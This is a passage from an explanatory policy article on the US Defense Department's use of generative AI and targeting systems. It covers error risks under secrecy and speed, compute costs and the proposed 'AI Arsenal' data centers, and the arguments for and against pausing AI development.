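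Much of the work on secret networks is also paperwork, and a bad summary of a secret budget meeting does about as much harm as a bad summary of an unclassified one. Mistakes can do more harm when a model helps choose or check targets. In his May testimony, Stanley said that the Maven Smart System and another data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". An error rate of 1% would mean more than 130 wrong targets. No public figure exists for the real rate, and Maven is separate from GenAI.mil, but Stanley's numbers show the scale at which the department already uses AI in combat.

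Speed makes such errors harder to catch. If a draft report takes five hours, an employee can send it back the next day, but an officer who gets a recommendation in seconds may feel pressed to act on it in minutes. Stanley elsewhere described the change in Central Command as "from weeks to hours", which would leave more time for checking, though he may have been describing different steps of the same process.

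Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Someone who knows the rule will eventually see a false statement about leave policy on GenAI.mil, but one in a special access program may have only a dozen readers. Secret networks are cut off from the internet, so a model there can't search the web to check its answers and has to rely on its training and the documents the department has loaded. Some of those will be intelligence reports, which can contradict one another or repeat an enemy's deception. However, intelligence analysts, unlike most office workers, are trained to weigh doubtful sources.

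### Computing capacity

Matching the size of the model to the task, Stanley's remedy for the shortage of computing power, could save a great deal. A common approximation for the computing needed to write an answer is:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters used × tokens written

A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets, and tokens are the word fragments it writes. A model that uses 400 billion parameters needs about 400 trillion operations to write a 500-token answer, and one that uses 20 billion needs a twentieth as many. If the department sent 80% of requests to the smaller model instead of sending them all to the larger one, it would use 24% as much computing (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05).

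A small model can probably reword an email as well as a large one, but it is more likely to fail on a long regulation with many exceptions. Software would have to choose a model for each request, and it would sometimes send a hard one to the small model. Having to ask three times would use up part of the saving from using the small model, and an error the employee didn't notice would be a bigger problem.

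Agents increase the demand because a single agent may call a model many times to finish a task. In April, users were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week. If each session took 20 calls, agents would have generated 3.6 million requests a week, more than the number of prompts people were sending. Stanley said in September that the department was reconsidering how it brings agents into its work.

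The department's larger response is the "AI Arsenal", a plan for its own computing centers. It has reportedly requested close to $30 billion for the plan. In testimony in May, Stanley described three tiers but did not give a cost.

| Tier | Power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National centers | 100 megawatts or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
| Regional centers | 10 megawatts or more | Adapting models to a region's equipment and dialects |
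| Movable units | Up to 1 megawatt | Analyzing drone video and signals near the fighting, even without a connection |

Industry estimates for a fully equipped AI data center range from roughly $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $30 billion would buy between 500 and 860 megawatts, or five to eight of the smallest national centers. That sum is nearly 40 times the combined ceilings of the department's four 2025 contracts. The spending might do little for GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, because the national centers are for training on classified data.

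Two of the figures Stanley used to support the plan are misleading. He spoke of building on 640 million acres of department land, but that is roughly what the whole federal government owns, and the department holds only a small part of it. He also contrasted $150–300 billion of Chinese state investment over recent decades with "tens of billions" in coordinated US federal investment. That comparison leaves out private money, which pays for most of the building in the United States. Earlier in the same testimony, he put private American spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone.

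His case for movable units is better. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so a force that depends on a few large data centers is clearly vulnerable.

### The argument against a slowdown

Stanley's answer to calls for slower AI development was that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported in the story about 2 million users. The remark is only a conclusion. Judging by Stanley's testimony and Hegseth's strategy, the argument behind it has four premises:

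1. More capable AI gives a military a large advantage.
2. If the United States slowed down, China and other rivals would not.
3. They would then catch up or take the lead.
4. Falling behind is more dangerous than the risks of moving fast.

Stanley can cite the campaign against Iran to support the first premise, although his evidence is about tools that already exist. The second is plausible if the United States announces a slowdown alone and asks for nothing in return. The third depends on how long the pause lasts. If the United States were six months ahead, it could pause for three months and still lead, though by less.

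Many supporters of a slowdown reject the fourth premise. They worry that developers may build systems they can't control, and that the first country to do so would also be the first to have an accident. They can cite one of the suppliers, Anthropic, which knows Claude better than anyone and judged it unfit to run weapons by itself. Hegseth, by contrast, wrote in January that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Nobody has measured either danger well enough to show which is greater.

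"Disarmament" is also a poor description of what most of these people ask for. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask anyone to stop using GPT-4. A similar pause today would leave Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, and the department could keep training staff, building agents and checking answers. The pause might ease the shortage that worries Stanley, because suppliers could use some of their training chips to answer prompts instead.

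The distinction between using existing models and developing new ones is less clear over a longer period. Users would keep finding faults that only retraining can fix, so an agreement to pause development would have to separate repairs from gains in capability. An advantage based on today's models would also shrink as rivals caught up. Still, GenAI.mil's popularity is not evidence against a pause, because its users work only with models that already exist.

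The open letter also called for the pause to include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders. Stanley's objection to acting alone does not apply to a pause that both the United States and China accept. Someone who shares his fear of falling behind and also thinks the race is dangerous has good reason to want such an agreement.

The hard part is checking that everyone complies. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can find a 100-megawatt data center, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or to records from the chips. Cheating would also become easier as better methods reduced the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

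Both sides of the argument can cite biological weapons as a precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because the military saw little use for them. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning them, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing.
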